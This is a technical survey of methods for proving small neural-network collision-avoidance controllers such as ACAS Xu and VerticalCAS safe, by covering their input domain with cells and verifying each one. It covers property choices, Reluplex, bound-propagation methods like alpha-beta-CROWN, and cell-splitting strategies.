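# Proving small neural network controllers safe by dividing their input space into cells

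## Collision-avoidance networks and the idea of a verified cover

Some neural networks that control machines take only a few numbers as input, such as a distance, an angle and a speed. With so few inputs, an engineer can divide the full range of inputs into boxes and try to prove, for each box, that the network never gives an unsafe answer inside it. If the boxes cover the whole range and every proof succeeds, the result holds for every input in the range, including those nobody has tested. Researchers have developed this idea mostly on one family of networks, which advise an aircraft how to turn when another comes near.

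### ACAS X and its table

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby traffic and issues instructions for avoiding it. The ACAS X family of systems is meant to succeed TCAS, partly because the current version often raises false alerts, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). ACAS Xa serves large crewed aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. ACAS Xu serves unmanned aircraft and adds instructions to turn. Nearly all the work on verifying networks concerns the turn instructions.

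ACAS Xu takes in seven quantities once a second that describe an encounter between the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system) and an intruder. The ranges below come from *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), which took them from the networks' training data.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
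| θ | direction to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | nine values from 0 to 100 s |
| a_prev | previous advisory | five values |

The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. τ is the only input that describes the vertical side of the encounter, and it is zero when the two aircraft fly at the same altitude. The previous advisory is included so that the system does not alternate between left and right. The system is meant to avoid a near midair collision, which in these studies means a horizontal separation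 below 500 ft once vertical separation is lost.

Nobody wrote the rules for choosing an advisory by hand. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the method on simplified versions of the system. The designer models the encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a (the advisories), a probability T(s′|s,a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ one second later, and a reward R(s,a) that penalizes near midair collisions, needless alerts and reversals of direction. Dynamic programming then computes a score Q for every advisory in every state, by repeating one update until the scores settle:

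Q(s,a) ← R(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

In words, the score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the expected score of the best advisory one second later, scaled down by a discount factor γ. The lookup table stores these scores on a grid of states. In flight, the system rounds the current encounter to the nearest grid point, reads off five scores and issues the advisory with the best one. (Papers differ on the sign. Where the table holds rewards the highest score wins, and where it holds costs the lowest wins.)

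A grid over seven variables is large. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, count 120 million states with five scores each. These 600 million numbers take up over 2 GB, even after they had thinned out the raw table of several hundred gigabytes by a factor of 180. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, read 3.23 GB of table data from disk, and Pagetti (2023) gives 4 GB. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, work with five tables of 944 MB, or 4.7 GB altogether, each with nearly 90 million states. The sources probably describe different versions of the table in different number formats, but every version is too large for the aircraft's computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen were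 aiming for less than 120 MB on older avionics, and Christensen and colleagues give 512 MB as the memory of a current flight management computer. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the table had to shrink.

### From one table to 45 networks

The solution was to replace the stored numbers with a function that computes them. The first version was a single neural network with about 600,000 parameters, which occupied 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Its training penalized errors most heavily when they would change which advisory ranked best, and the trained network chose a different best advisory from the table in about 2% of grid states. It was also fifty times slower than a table lookup, too slow for a system that may face thirty intruders and has one second to respond. Julian and colleagues therefore used 45 small networks instead, one for each combination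 of nine values of τ and five previous advisories, so that only one runs for any given state.

In the version that later researchers adopted, each network has the five remaining inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and five outputs, one score per advisory. Every hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, which take up about 53 KB, and all 45 networks together take up less than 3 MB.

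Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table's answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it called for a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement for turns with their single large network, measured against the table on which they had trained it. Part of the gap may therefore come from a change of table rather than poor training. Even so, a high average is a poor measure of how faithful the networks are, because the easy, empty parts of the sky dominate it.

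Julian and Kochenderfer describe these networks as research prototypes trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table. The operational system still uses tables, so a flaw in the networks is not evidence of a flaw in that system, and a proof about the networks does not apply to it. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer also released two simplified imitations, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, which anyone can rebuild. HorizontalCAS keeps both aircraft at constant speed, so each of its networks has only three inputs.

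### Tests at points and proofs over boxes

In simulations of 10 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen measured a near-midair-collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the 45 final networks, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. They also wrote that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state. A table has finitely many entries and the system rounds every encounter to one of them, so an engineer could in principle check every decision it can produce. But a network computes a separate answer for every real-valued input, and there are infinitely many others between any two tested inputs. This is a serious obstacle to certification. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* makes exhaustive verification a precondition for putting such a network on an aircraft.

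A made-up example with one input shows what a proof adds. Hold everything about an encounter constant except the distance x, in thousands of feet, and suppose that a tiny network with two neurons computes the margin by which some turn outscores clear of conflict:

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x − 1) + 2 · ReLU(x − 3)

The safety property requires the ownship to turn whenever the intruder is within 6,000 ft, so f(x) must be positive from x = 0 to x = 6. Tests at 0, 2, 4 and 6 all pass, with values of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. But at x = 3 the value is −0.5, and everywhere between 2.5 and 3.5 the network outputs "clear of conflict" instead of a turn.

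A proof uses rectangles instead of dots. It divides the range into the intervals [0, 2], [2, 4] and [4, 6] and places a rectangle over each one, tall enough to contain the curve there.

- On [0, 2], the first ReLU term lies between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so f lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The whole rectangle stands above zero. The property is *proved* for every distance in the interval.
- On [2, 4], the input x = 3 violates the property, which is thereby *refuted*. One bad input is enough for this, and half of the interval is in fact fine.
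- On [4, 6], ReLU(x − 1) lies between 3 and 5 and 2 · ReLU(x − 3) between 2 and 6. Combining the worst cases puts f between −1.5 and 4.5, so the rectangle reaches below zero, yet no input in the interval gives a negative value. The true minimum is 0.5. The calculation paired the first neuron's value at x = 6 with the second neuron's value at x = 4, which no single distance can produce. The interval stays *unresolved*.

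With five inputs, the intervals become five-dimensional boxes, and the same terms apply. The operating domain is the set of inputs the controller is meant to handle, given as a range for each input. A cell is a box in that domain, with one interval per input (some papers write "p-box" or "partition element"). A cover is a set of cells whose union contains the operating domain, and it is complete when every cell has a proof. If the cells C₁, …, Cₙ cover the domain D, and the property holds for all x in each Cᵢ, then it holds for all x in D. This inference is trivial, so all the work is in proving the property for each cell.

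The rectangle in the example is an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. A verifier is sound if it returns "proved" only when the property really holds. A verifier that reasons from over-approximations can be sound and still leave many cells unresolved. A complete verifier, given enough time, ends with either a proof or a violating input. On [4, 6] it would establish that both neurons are active throughout, so f(x) = x − 3.5 exactly, which is enough to complete the proof. But a complete verifier also leaves a cell unresolved if it reaches its time limit. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, note that complete methods often need a lot of computation on networks of realistic size, while over-approximation scales better.

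Christensen and colleagues ran each of their HorizontalCAS networks on all 53,792 of its grid states. They point out that this check certifies agreement with the table only at those states, whereas proofs over boxes certify it across continuous regions.

### Reluplex and the benchmark

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) first tried to prove properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex handled networks with 300 neurons and is complete in principle.

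Reluplex searches for an input that violates the desired property. It takes a box of inputs and the opposite of the property, and writes the network as linear equations plus one constraint per neuron requiring the neuron's output to equal the ReLU of its input. The simplex algorithm, the standard procedure for linear constraints, cannot process the ReLU constraints directly, so Reluplex allows them to be violated temporarily and repairs them one at a time during the search. After repairing the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active (output equal to input) and one with it inactive (output zero). A solution in any branch is an input on which the network violates the property. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the box contains no such input.

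In the worst case, 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time on the hardest instances. In their runs, the nesting of case splits stayed far below 300 levels, but checking one property still took about four and a half days of computing over 41 networks and timed out on four more. The algorithm is sound in theory, but the program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues state that its safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

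The networks and the ten properties that Katz and colleagues chose for them became a standard test for verification tools. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) reran this test with a different method, which still timed out on three networks for one property. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the original algorithm to handle convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

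These proofs did not form a cover. Julian and Kochenderfer call the properties sanity checks, and a single correct decision does not show that an encounter ends safely. The boxes were also small. One property concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft straight ahead and closing, with both aircraft near top speed. Its box fills about one forty-millionth of the volume of the operating domain. Volume is a crude measure, since most of the domain is distant traffic, but the proof does not apply outside that box. Only one of the ten properties had a box that spanned a network's entire operating domain, and Reluplex ran out of time on it.

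## Choosing the operating domain and the property each cell must satisfy

Before proving anything, an engineer has to decide which inputs the cells must cover and what must be true inside each cell. Research groups have made these choices differently, even for the same aircraft system, and the value of a complete cover depends heavily on them.

### Input ranges and what lies beyond them

For HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, Christensen and colleagues took the input ranges from the open-source code and compared them with the aviation standards for ACAS X, which, for example, cap ground speed at 600 knots. Some earlier definitions of the domain also included the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. A cover has to leave these out because they are not inputs to the network.

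The choice of ranges is partly a matter of judgment. In the VerticalCAS domain of Christensen and colleagues, the intruder can be up to 8,000 ft above or below the ownship and up to 40 seconds away. For the same system, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,500 ft and 60 seconds. Neither domain contains the other, so a proof that covers all of one would leave part of the other unproved.

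Sensors can also report values outside whatever range is chosen. A lookup table gives any distance beyond its last entry that entry's advisory, but a network extrapolates. An easy fix is to clip every input to its range before the network runs, so that every reading is mapped into the domain and the cover applies to it.

Designers sometimes replace an input that is within range with another value. In the vertical systems, τ is the time left until the loss of horizontal separation. The VerticalCAS table tends to give "clear of conflict" when a collision is imminent and unavoidable, so *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) evaluates the system at τ = 6 seconds whenever τ is smaller. No cells are needed below 6 seconds, but the network's output at 6 seconds must be acceptable for every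 shorter time too, and the proof must account for this substitution.

### Separate networks, coordinates and wrapped angles

HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory, and ACAS Xu is divided the same way. VerticalCAS takes τ as an input, so it needs only nine networks, one per previous advisory. Each network needs its own cover, though a few are trivial. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks for ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. They left five out of their robustness checks because the table always advises "clear of conflict" at the largest value of τ, so a constant can replace the network there.

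Their system rounds τ down to the nearest value that has a network. With networks at 20 and 40 seconds, the 20-second network also decides at 39 seconds, so the cover must certify the rounding rule as well as the networks. τ may not be the best input to divide by. When Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables into decision diagrams, which test one bit of the state at a time, the most compact diagrams tested the bits of τ last. They infer that τ has limited influence on the advisory compared with the other inputs.

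The choice of coordinates affects the shape of the cells. Irfan and colleagues replaced the distance ρ and bearing θ with a position x = ρ cos θ, y = ρ sin θ, because the equations for how an encounter develops are easier to bound in that form. But their table uses ρ and θ, and a box in ρ and θ becomes a piece of a ring in x and y, with two curved sides. Their verifier accepts only straight sides, so they replaced each curve with straight lines just inside it. They chose the inside so that any violation they found would be genuine.

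That is sensible when looking for violations, but it leaves slivers between neighbouring pieces that are not covered by any query. For a piece 9 degrees wide at the table's maximum distance of 36,656 ft, the sliver is about 113 ft deep. To cover the whole domain, the lines would have to lie just outside the curves, so that the pieces overlap. The square domain in x and y also has corners about 51,800 ft from the ownship, far beyond the table's maximum distance.

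Using Cartesian position does avoid a jump in the bearing input. Bearings of +180 and −180 degrees both mean "directly behind", but the network receives two different numbers and can give two different answers. Christensen and colleagues suspect that this jump is one reason their HorizontalCAS networks make more errors than their VerticalCAS networks, which have no angles among their inputs. As future work, they suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead. That would complicate verification, because each angle would take up two inputs and most points in a box of sines and cosines correspond to no angle, since the two squares must add up to one.

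The intruder's relative heading ψ also wraps at ±180 degrees, and changing the position coordinates does not fix this. If the network takes the raw angle, any cell that crosses that line has to become two boxes.

### Coverage as the European regulator uses the word

Regulators call the operating domain the operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning in aviation, and a proposed new issue was out for consultation in 2026. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA asks applicants to state the data quality they need, and later to confirm that the test data are complete and representative enough across the whole domain. Data are complete if they span the combinations of input values, and representative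 if they follow the distribution prescribed for the domain. EASA names some standard statistical tests for representativeness but sets no numerical threshold for either quality.

In their April paper, Stefani and colleagues propose a way to demonstrate completeness. The engineer merges related inputs, keeps the combinations that are physically possible and relevant, divides them into bins, and checks that every bin contains at least one test scenario. In their VerticalCAS trial, they divided relative altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's climb rate into 32, and time into 60. With nine previous advisories, that makes 55,296,000 combinations. They then put all previous advisories into one bin and, because the intruder flew level in their scenarios, did the same with the intruder's climb rate. This left 192,000 combinations.

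Physics removed more. The ownship can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 ft per minute, or about 53 ft per second. To end up within 100 ft vertically after τ seconds, a level intruder must therefore now be within

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53τ) feet.

Stefani and colleagues excluded everything beyond this bound, along with encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, and an existing database of 1.97 million simulated states covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. They had not designed those simulations for coverage, and the procedure also lists the missing combinations.

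Two of these reductions are risky to copy when the goal is a proof. Each previous advisory has its own VerticalCAS network, so a bin that merges previous advisories can count as covered when only one of the nine networks has run there. Aircraft that are moving apart can also become unsafe if a bad advisory turns one of them back, which is the kind of failure a verifier should look for.

Stefani and colleagues point out that a covered bin is one where somebody has run a test, and the network may still behave incorrectly there. Covering the whole domain with proved cells would meet a much stronger standard. A proof holds however often aircraft enter the cell, so representativeness doesn't affect it, but it does matter for unresolved cells, where one would like to know how much traffic passes through.

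### Hand-written rules

The most direct kind of property is a rule that an expert writes down for a particular situation. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks are all of this kind. The third one reads in full:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. These networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so the rule forbids them from choosing "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is close ahead and approaching.

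| No. | Networks | Situation | Required output | Result with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | distant intruder, much slower than the ownship | score of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | held on 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | 36 | same as no. 1, after a turn advisory | "clear of conflict" does not score worst | held on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | 42 | intruder close ahead, approaching | not "clear of conflict" | held on all |
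| 4 | 42 | intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | not "clear of conflict" | held on all |
| 5 | 1 | near intruder approaching from the left | strong right | held |
| 6 | 1 | intruder at least 12,000 ft away and well off the nose | "clear of conflict" | held |
| 7 | 1 | τ = 100 s, all values of the other inputs | no strong turn | timed out |
| 8 | 1 | τ = 100 s, intruder behind, previous advisory weak left | "clear of conflict" or weak left | violated |
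| 9 | 1 | nearby intruder, previous advisory weak right | strong left | held |
| 10 | 1 | intruder at least 36,000 ft away | "clear of conflict" | held |

A rule like this is easy to read and dispute, but its author can get it wrong. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, and Katz and colleagues then decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Property 1 limits a score but doesn't determine which advisory is chosen, so a network can satisfy it and still advise a turn.

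Some of the domains also have small mistakes. Property 3 includes intruders up to 2.4 degrees off a head-on course, but only on one side, because their mirror images have ψ close to −π and fall outside the box. Property 6 extends to 62,000 ft, although the training data end at 60,760 ft.

The larger weakness is that nobody has a list of such rules that covers the whole domain. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* also objects that the ten properties have no explicit link to the avoidance standard, and judges them insufficient for certification. Tool developers still use them as a benchmark. The version described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) has 186 tasks, which test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Tools have 116 seconds per task,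 and correctly finding a violation earns as many points as a correct proof.

### Agreement with the table

The lookup table supplies a requirement for the whole domain without anybody having to write rules. Let N(C) be the set of advisories that the network gives somewhere in cell C, and T(C) the set that the table gives there. The cell passes if

N(C) ⊆ T(C).

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* uses this property and places cell edges at the table's grid values, so T(C) contains the advisories stored at the cell's corners. The goal is a hybrid controller that uses the table wherever a cell fails. The study held both speeds constant and set τ to zero. With these settings, all corners had the same advisory in 87% of the cells, so the network had to give that advisory throughout the cell to pass.

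In the other 13%, the property is looser than it seems. If some corners of a cell store strong left and others strong right, a network passes if it outputs strong left everywhere in the cell, even next to the corners that store strong right. This leniency is hard to avoid because the table switches abruptly halfway between grid points, and no one would expect the network's decision boundary to fall in exactly the same place.

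### A constant advisory around sample points

Researchers on image recognition often ask whether a small change to an input can change the network's answer. For a cell, the corresponding property is that the network gives the same advisory, or label, throughout a region around points whose correct label is known. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues built a tool called DeepSafe on this idea, and it yielded 177 proved regions for ACAS Xu. In 125 of them no other label can occur, while in the remaining 52 the proof excludes only specific labels, so the network may still give several advisories there. The regions do not cover the whole input space, because they grow around sample points and nothing makes them meet.

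Irfan and colleagues came closer to covering the whole domain. They grouped adjacent table entries with the same advisory and packed each group into boxes that contain no entry with a different one. They then used the Marabou verifier to check whether the network gave that advisory everywhere in the box. If it did not, they split the box into four and checked each part, repeating this until each side was 5% of the input's range. They recorded the share of the original box's volume that passed.

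On 36,375 boxes, a random sample of about 1%, the median network satisfied the property on 99.66% of the volume. Of the 45 networks tested, 41 satisfied it on more than 95% of the volume, and the worst satisfied it on 67.03%. Every network violated it somewhere.

These percentages describe only the boxes. Each box ends at the outermost table entries that share its advisory, so strips between neighbouring boxes belong to none of them. The gaps are deliberate, because the advisory has to change somewhere near a decision boundary and requiring a constant label there would be wrong. But the choice between turning left and turning right is most delicate in those strips, and a cover has to include them. Irfan and colleagues also note that some of the omitted space is nowhere near a boundary, and they leave a second pass to recover it to later work.

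### Regions that the equations of motion show to be safe

All the properties so far take the right advisory from either an expert's judgment or the table. Julian and colleagues instead asked whether an advisory can still prevent a collision. They worked with VerticalCAS, whose advisories include "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more". A near midair collision here means an intruder within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

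An advisory sets a target climb rate w and a minimum acceleration a. If the ownship starts at climb rate v and complies as slowly as the rules permit, its change in height after t seconds is

- ½at² + vt, until it reaches the target rate, and
- wt − (w − v)²/2a from then on.

For example, an aircraft in level flight may receive the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute (25 ft/s). At the minimum acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s², it reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 161 ft after 8 seconds. A level intruder that starts at the same height or lower is then more than 100 ft below. Such positions form the advisory's safe region. The network's inputs do not include the horizontal closing speed, so they do not show when the intruder will have passed. Julian and colleagues therefore assumed that the intruder may never pass and required vertical separation at all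 later times.

This is stricter than necessary, because the system can change its advisory every second. An advisory is therefore called *safeable* if, after one second of following it, the strongest available reversal or strengthening would still avoid the collision. The network must never give an unsafeable advisory where a safeable one exists. If this property holds everywhere, and the aircraft move as the equations assume, an intruder that starts in a safeable position never causes a near midair collision.

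Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so Julian and colleagues replaced the parabolas with line segments that slightly enlarge the unsafeable region. They divided the ownship's climb rates into 100 intervals of 2 ft per second and cut each region into thin slices of time. These slices serve as the cells, though their sloping edges mean they are not quite boxes.

The 42,032 queries took 11 hours on nine threads and produced 3,957 violations, or 9.4%. Most involved "clear of conflict", and among networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict", violations were densest about seven seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. Because of the enlargement, some of these advisories may actually be safeable. The queries also left out positions from which no advisory can prevent a collision, so the property does not cover the network's behavior there. The results also depend on the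 motion model, because the region in which an advisory is safe shrinks if a pilot responds late.

### A list instead of a verdict

An engineer can also have the verifier record which advisories the network can give in each cell, and leave the question of whether they are safe to a later proof. Irfan and colleagues did this on a grid of 34.6 million cells, taking about four hours of computing per network, to prepare for a proof over whole encounters. No cell can fail at this stage, so a complete set of lists does not by itself show that the network is safe. If the verifier over-approximates, a list may include advisories that the network never gives in that cell, which makes the later proof harder but does not make it unsound.

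### One cell under all five properties

Suppose a cell covers the states in which both aircraft fly level, the intruder is 40 to 60 ft below the ownship, and horizontal separation will be lost in 8 to 10 seconds. The table advises a climb at 1,500 ft per minute throughout the cell. The network advises the same climb in most of the cell but a descent at 1,500 ft per minute in one corner.

| Property | Verdict | Reason |
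|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule: never "clear of conflict" here | proved | the network always advises a manoeuvre |
| Agreement with the table | refuted | the table never advises a descent |
| Constant advisory | refuted | two advisories occur |
| Safe region | proved | both manoeuvres give more than 100 ft of separation |
| List of advisories | none | the verifier records "climb, descend" |

The descent barely passes the fourth test. After 8 seconds, the ownship is 161 ft below its starting height and the intruder is at most 60 ft below that height, so they are at least 101 ft apart vertically. A reviewer might well prefer the climb, in which case the table's stricter result is useful.

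Suppose the table stores "clear of conflict" at every corner of the same cell because its model is flawed or its grid is too coarse. A network that copies this advice passes the agreement test, even though the two aircraft will stay within 60 ft of each other vertically unless a later advisory separates them, while a network that advises climbing out of danger fails. Agreement is measured only against the table, so a proof of agreement guarantees that the network reproduces any fault in the table.

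The VerticalCAS table tends to advise "clear of conflict" just before an unavoidable collision, which led Julian and colleagues to bypass it below six seconds. A network that matched the table perfectly would give the same advice.

A network that disagrees with the table is not necessarily less safe. Irfan and colleagues computed how much horizontal separation they could guarantee for encounters at one fixed pair of speeds. With exact turn rates and an intruder that may start above or below the ownship, they proved at least 1,000 ft for the networks and 781 ft for the table. When they allowed turn rates to vary by 0.1 degrees per second, these figures fell to 819 ft and 410 ft. With exact turn rates and an intruder that starts at the same altitude, the table's guarantee was slightly higher, at 2,756 ft against 2,601 ft for the networks. All of these figures are lower bounds from over-approximations,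 so the 410 ft result does not mean the table is unsafe.

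## Proving a cell, and splitting it when the proof fails

After choosing a domain and a property, the engineer can start with one large cell, often the network's whole operating domain, and run a loop.

1. Compute bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the cell.
2. If even the worst value within the bounds meets the property, mark the cell as proved.
3. If not, run the network on some inputs from the cell. An input that violates the property refutes the cell.
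4. If no violation turns up, cut the cell into smaller cells and put each one through the same steps.

The loop ends when no cells are left to process. In practice, the engineer also sets a minimum cell size or a time limit, and any cell that reaches this limit before it is proved safe or unsafe stays unresolved. Some tools search for violations before they compute bounds, because running the network on one input is very fast.

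Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe this loop as the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in both 2025 and 2026. They write every property in the form F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. A property of an advisory system compares scores, so F should be the difference between two scores. Suppose the score for a left turn always exceeds the score for a right turn by exactly 1, and the right-turn score varies from 0 to 10 over the cell. Bounding the scores separately gives 1 to 11 for left and 0 to 10 for right. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that left always scores higher, whereas bounding the difference gives exactly 1, which does.

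### Three ways to bound the output

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method, and it produced the rectangles in the earlier one-input example. It works through the network one neuron at a time, bounding each neuron's output from the ranges of its inputs. If a neuron computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and each xᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], then z is largest when xᵢ = uᵢ for every positive wᵢ and xᵢ = lᵢ for every negative wᵢ, and smallest when those choices are reversed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the range [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

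The weakness of this method shows up in a small network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂)

The first two terms add up to |x₁| and the last two to |x₂|, so the output is |x₁| + |x₂|. Its true maximum is 2, at the four corners of the square. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 2.5.

Over the whole square, each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. That bound is too high to prove the property, and no test point can refute the property because it is true, so the verifier splits x₁ at zero. In the half where x₁ runs from 0 to 1, ReLU(−x₁) is always zero, and the bound drops to 3. The other half also has a bound of 3. Splitting x₂ in both halves removes another term and lowers the bound to 2 in each quarter, which proves the property. The proof uses four cells and takes seven bound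 computations, including three for the larger cells that failed.

As in the one-input example, interval arithmetic does not track that two neurons depend on the same input, so the bound of 4 includes a 1 from each of ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁).

Symbolic bounds keep some of that information. ReluVal, a verifier that Wang and colleagues published in 2018, passes a formula in terms of the network's inputs from neuron to neuron and converts it to numeric bounds as late as possible. If a neuron's input is never negative in the cell, ReLU leaves the formula unchanged. If the input is never positive, the output is zero. In either case, the neuron is *stable* on the cell. If the input can take either sign, the neuron is *unstable*, and ReluVal has to replace at least part of the formula with a numeric range.

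This is enough to settle the interval [4, 6] in the one-input example, where both neurons are stable. But on the square all four neurons are unstable, so symbolic bounds give the same 4, 3 and 2 as interval arithmetic, and the proof still needs four cells.

Linear relaxation deals with the unstable neurons directly. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that never goes below it and one that never goes above it. For an input z in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u):

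ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The graph bends upwards, so the line between its ends lies on or above it everywhere. The gap is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the width of [l, u]. Smaller cells therefore give tighter lines, and the gap disappears once a neuron becomes stable.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are

ReLU(x₁) ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x₁) ≤ (−x₁ + 1)/2.

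When the verifier adds them, x₁ cancels and leaves 1. The two terms in x₂ also add up to at most 1. The bound on the whole output is therefore 2, which is the true maximum, so one cell is enough.

| Cell | Interval arithmetic | Symbolic bounds | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | at most 4 | at most 4 | at most 2 |
| Half (one input split) | at most 3 | at most 3 | not needed |
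| Quarter (both inputs split) | at most 2 | at most 2 | not needed |
| Cells in the proof | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In a network with several layers, the verifier first finds the bounds l and u on the input of every hidden neuron, because the lines depend on them. To bound the output from above, it then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if it is negative. This leaves an expression a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b in the network's inputs. The expression is largest at a corner of the cell, which the verifier finds from the signs of the coefficients.

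The lower line can be any αz with α between 0 and 1, because all of these lines stay on or below the ReLU. Every such choice gives a sound bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, which explains the α in its name. A poor adjustment can waste time but can't produce a false proof. The β refers to a method for including the constraints from neuron splits, described below.

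### Looking for a violation

Testing sample points first can avoid running the verifier on a false property. The choice of points matters even in the two-input example. Suppose the property were that the output never exceeds 1.5. A test at the centre of the square would pass because the output there is 0, but a test at any corner would disprove the property because the output there is 2.

Many tools use projected gradient descent to search beyond a fixed set of points. They start from a random input, move it in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, pull it back whenever it leaves the cell, and restart from elsewhere if it gets stuck. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, allows 10,000 restarts in its published settings for running α,β-CROWN on the ACAS Xu networks.

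*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on an ACAS Xu benchmark with 47 violated properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, found violations of 38 using projected gradient descent. SobolBox, which combines evenly spread samples with numerical optimisation, found 42. Most violations are therefore easy to find, but a search that finds none is weak evidence that none exists.

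SobolBox also reports that a property holds when its sampling and optimisation find nothing close to a violation. It did this for 115 ACAS Xu instances in 2026, and the organisers gave it full points for them. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. They may all be right, but they can't serve as proofs in a cover, because each is based only on the points the tool visited.

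A refutation is much easier to check than a proof, since anyone can run the network on the reported input. The organisers of the 2026 competition tightened this check by requiring the input to lie inside the stated box with no tolerance and by recomputing the output themselves.

### Choosing which input to split

The longest-edge rule halves the widest side of the cell, after dividing each side by the full range of its input to put them on a common scale. In ACAS Xu, distance runs to 60,760 ft while angles run from −π to π, so without this scaling the rule would halve distance 14 times, into more than 16,000 slices, before halving any angle. The rule doesn't take the network into account, but it eventually shrinks every side. Since the bounds tighten as a cell shrinks in all directions, the loop must finish whenever the property holds with some margin.

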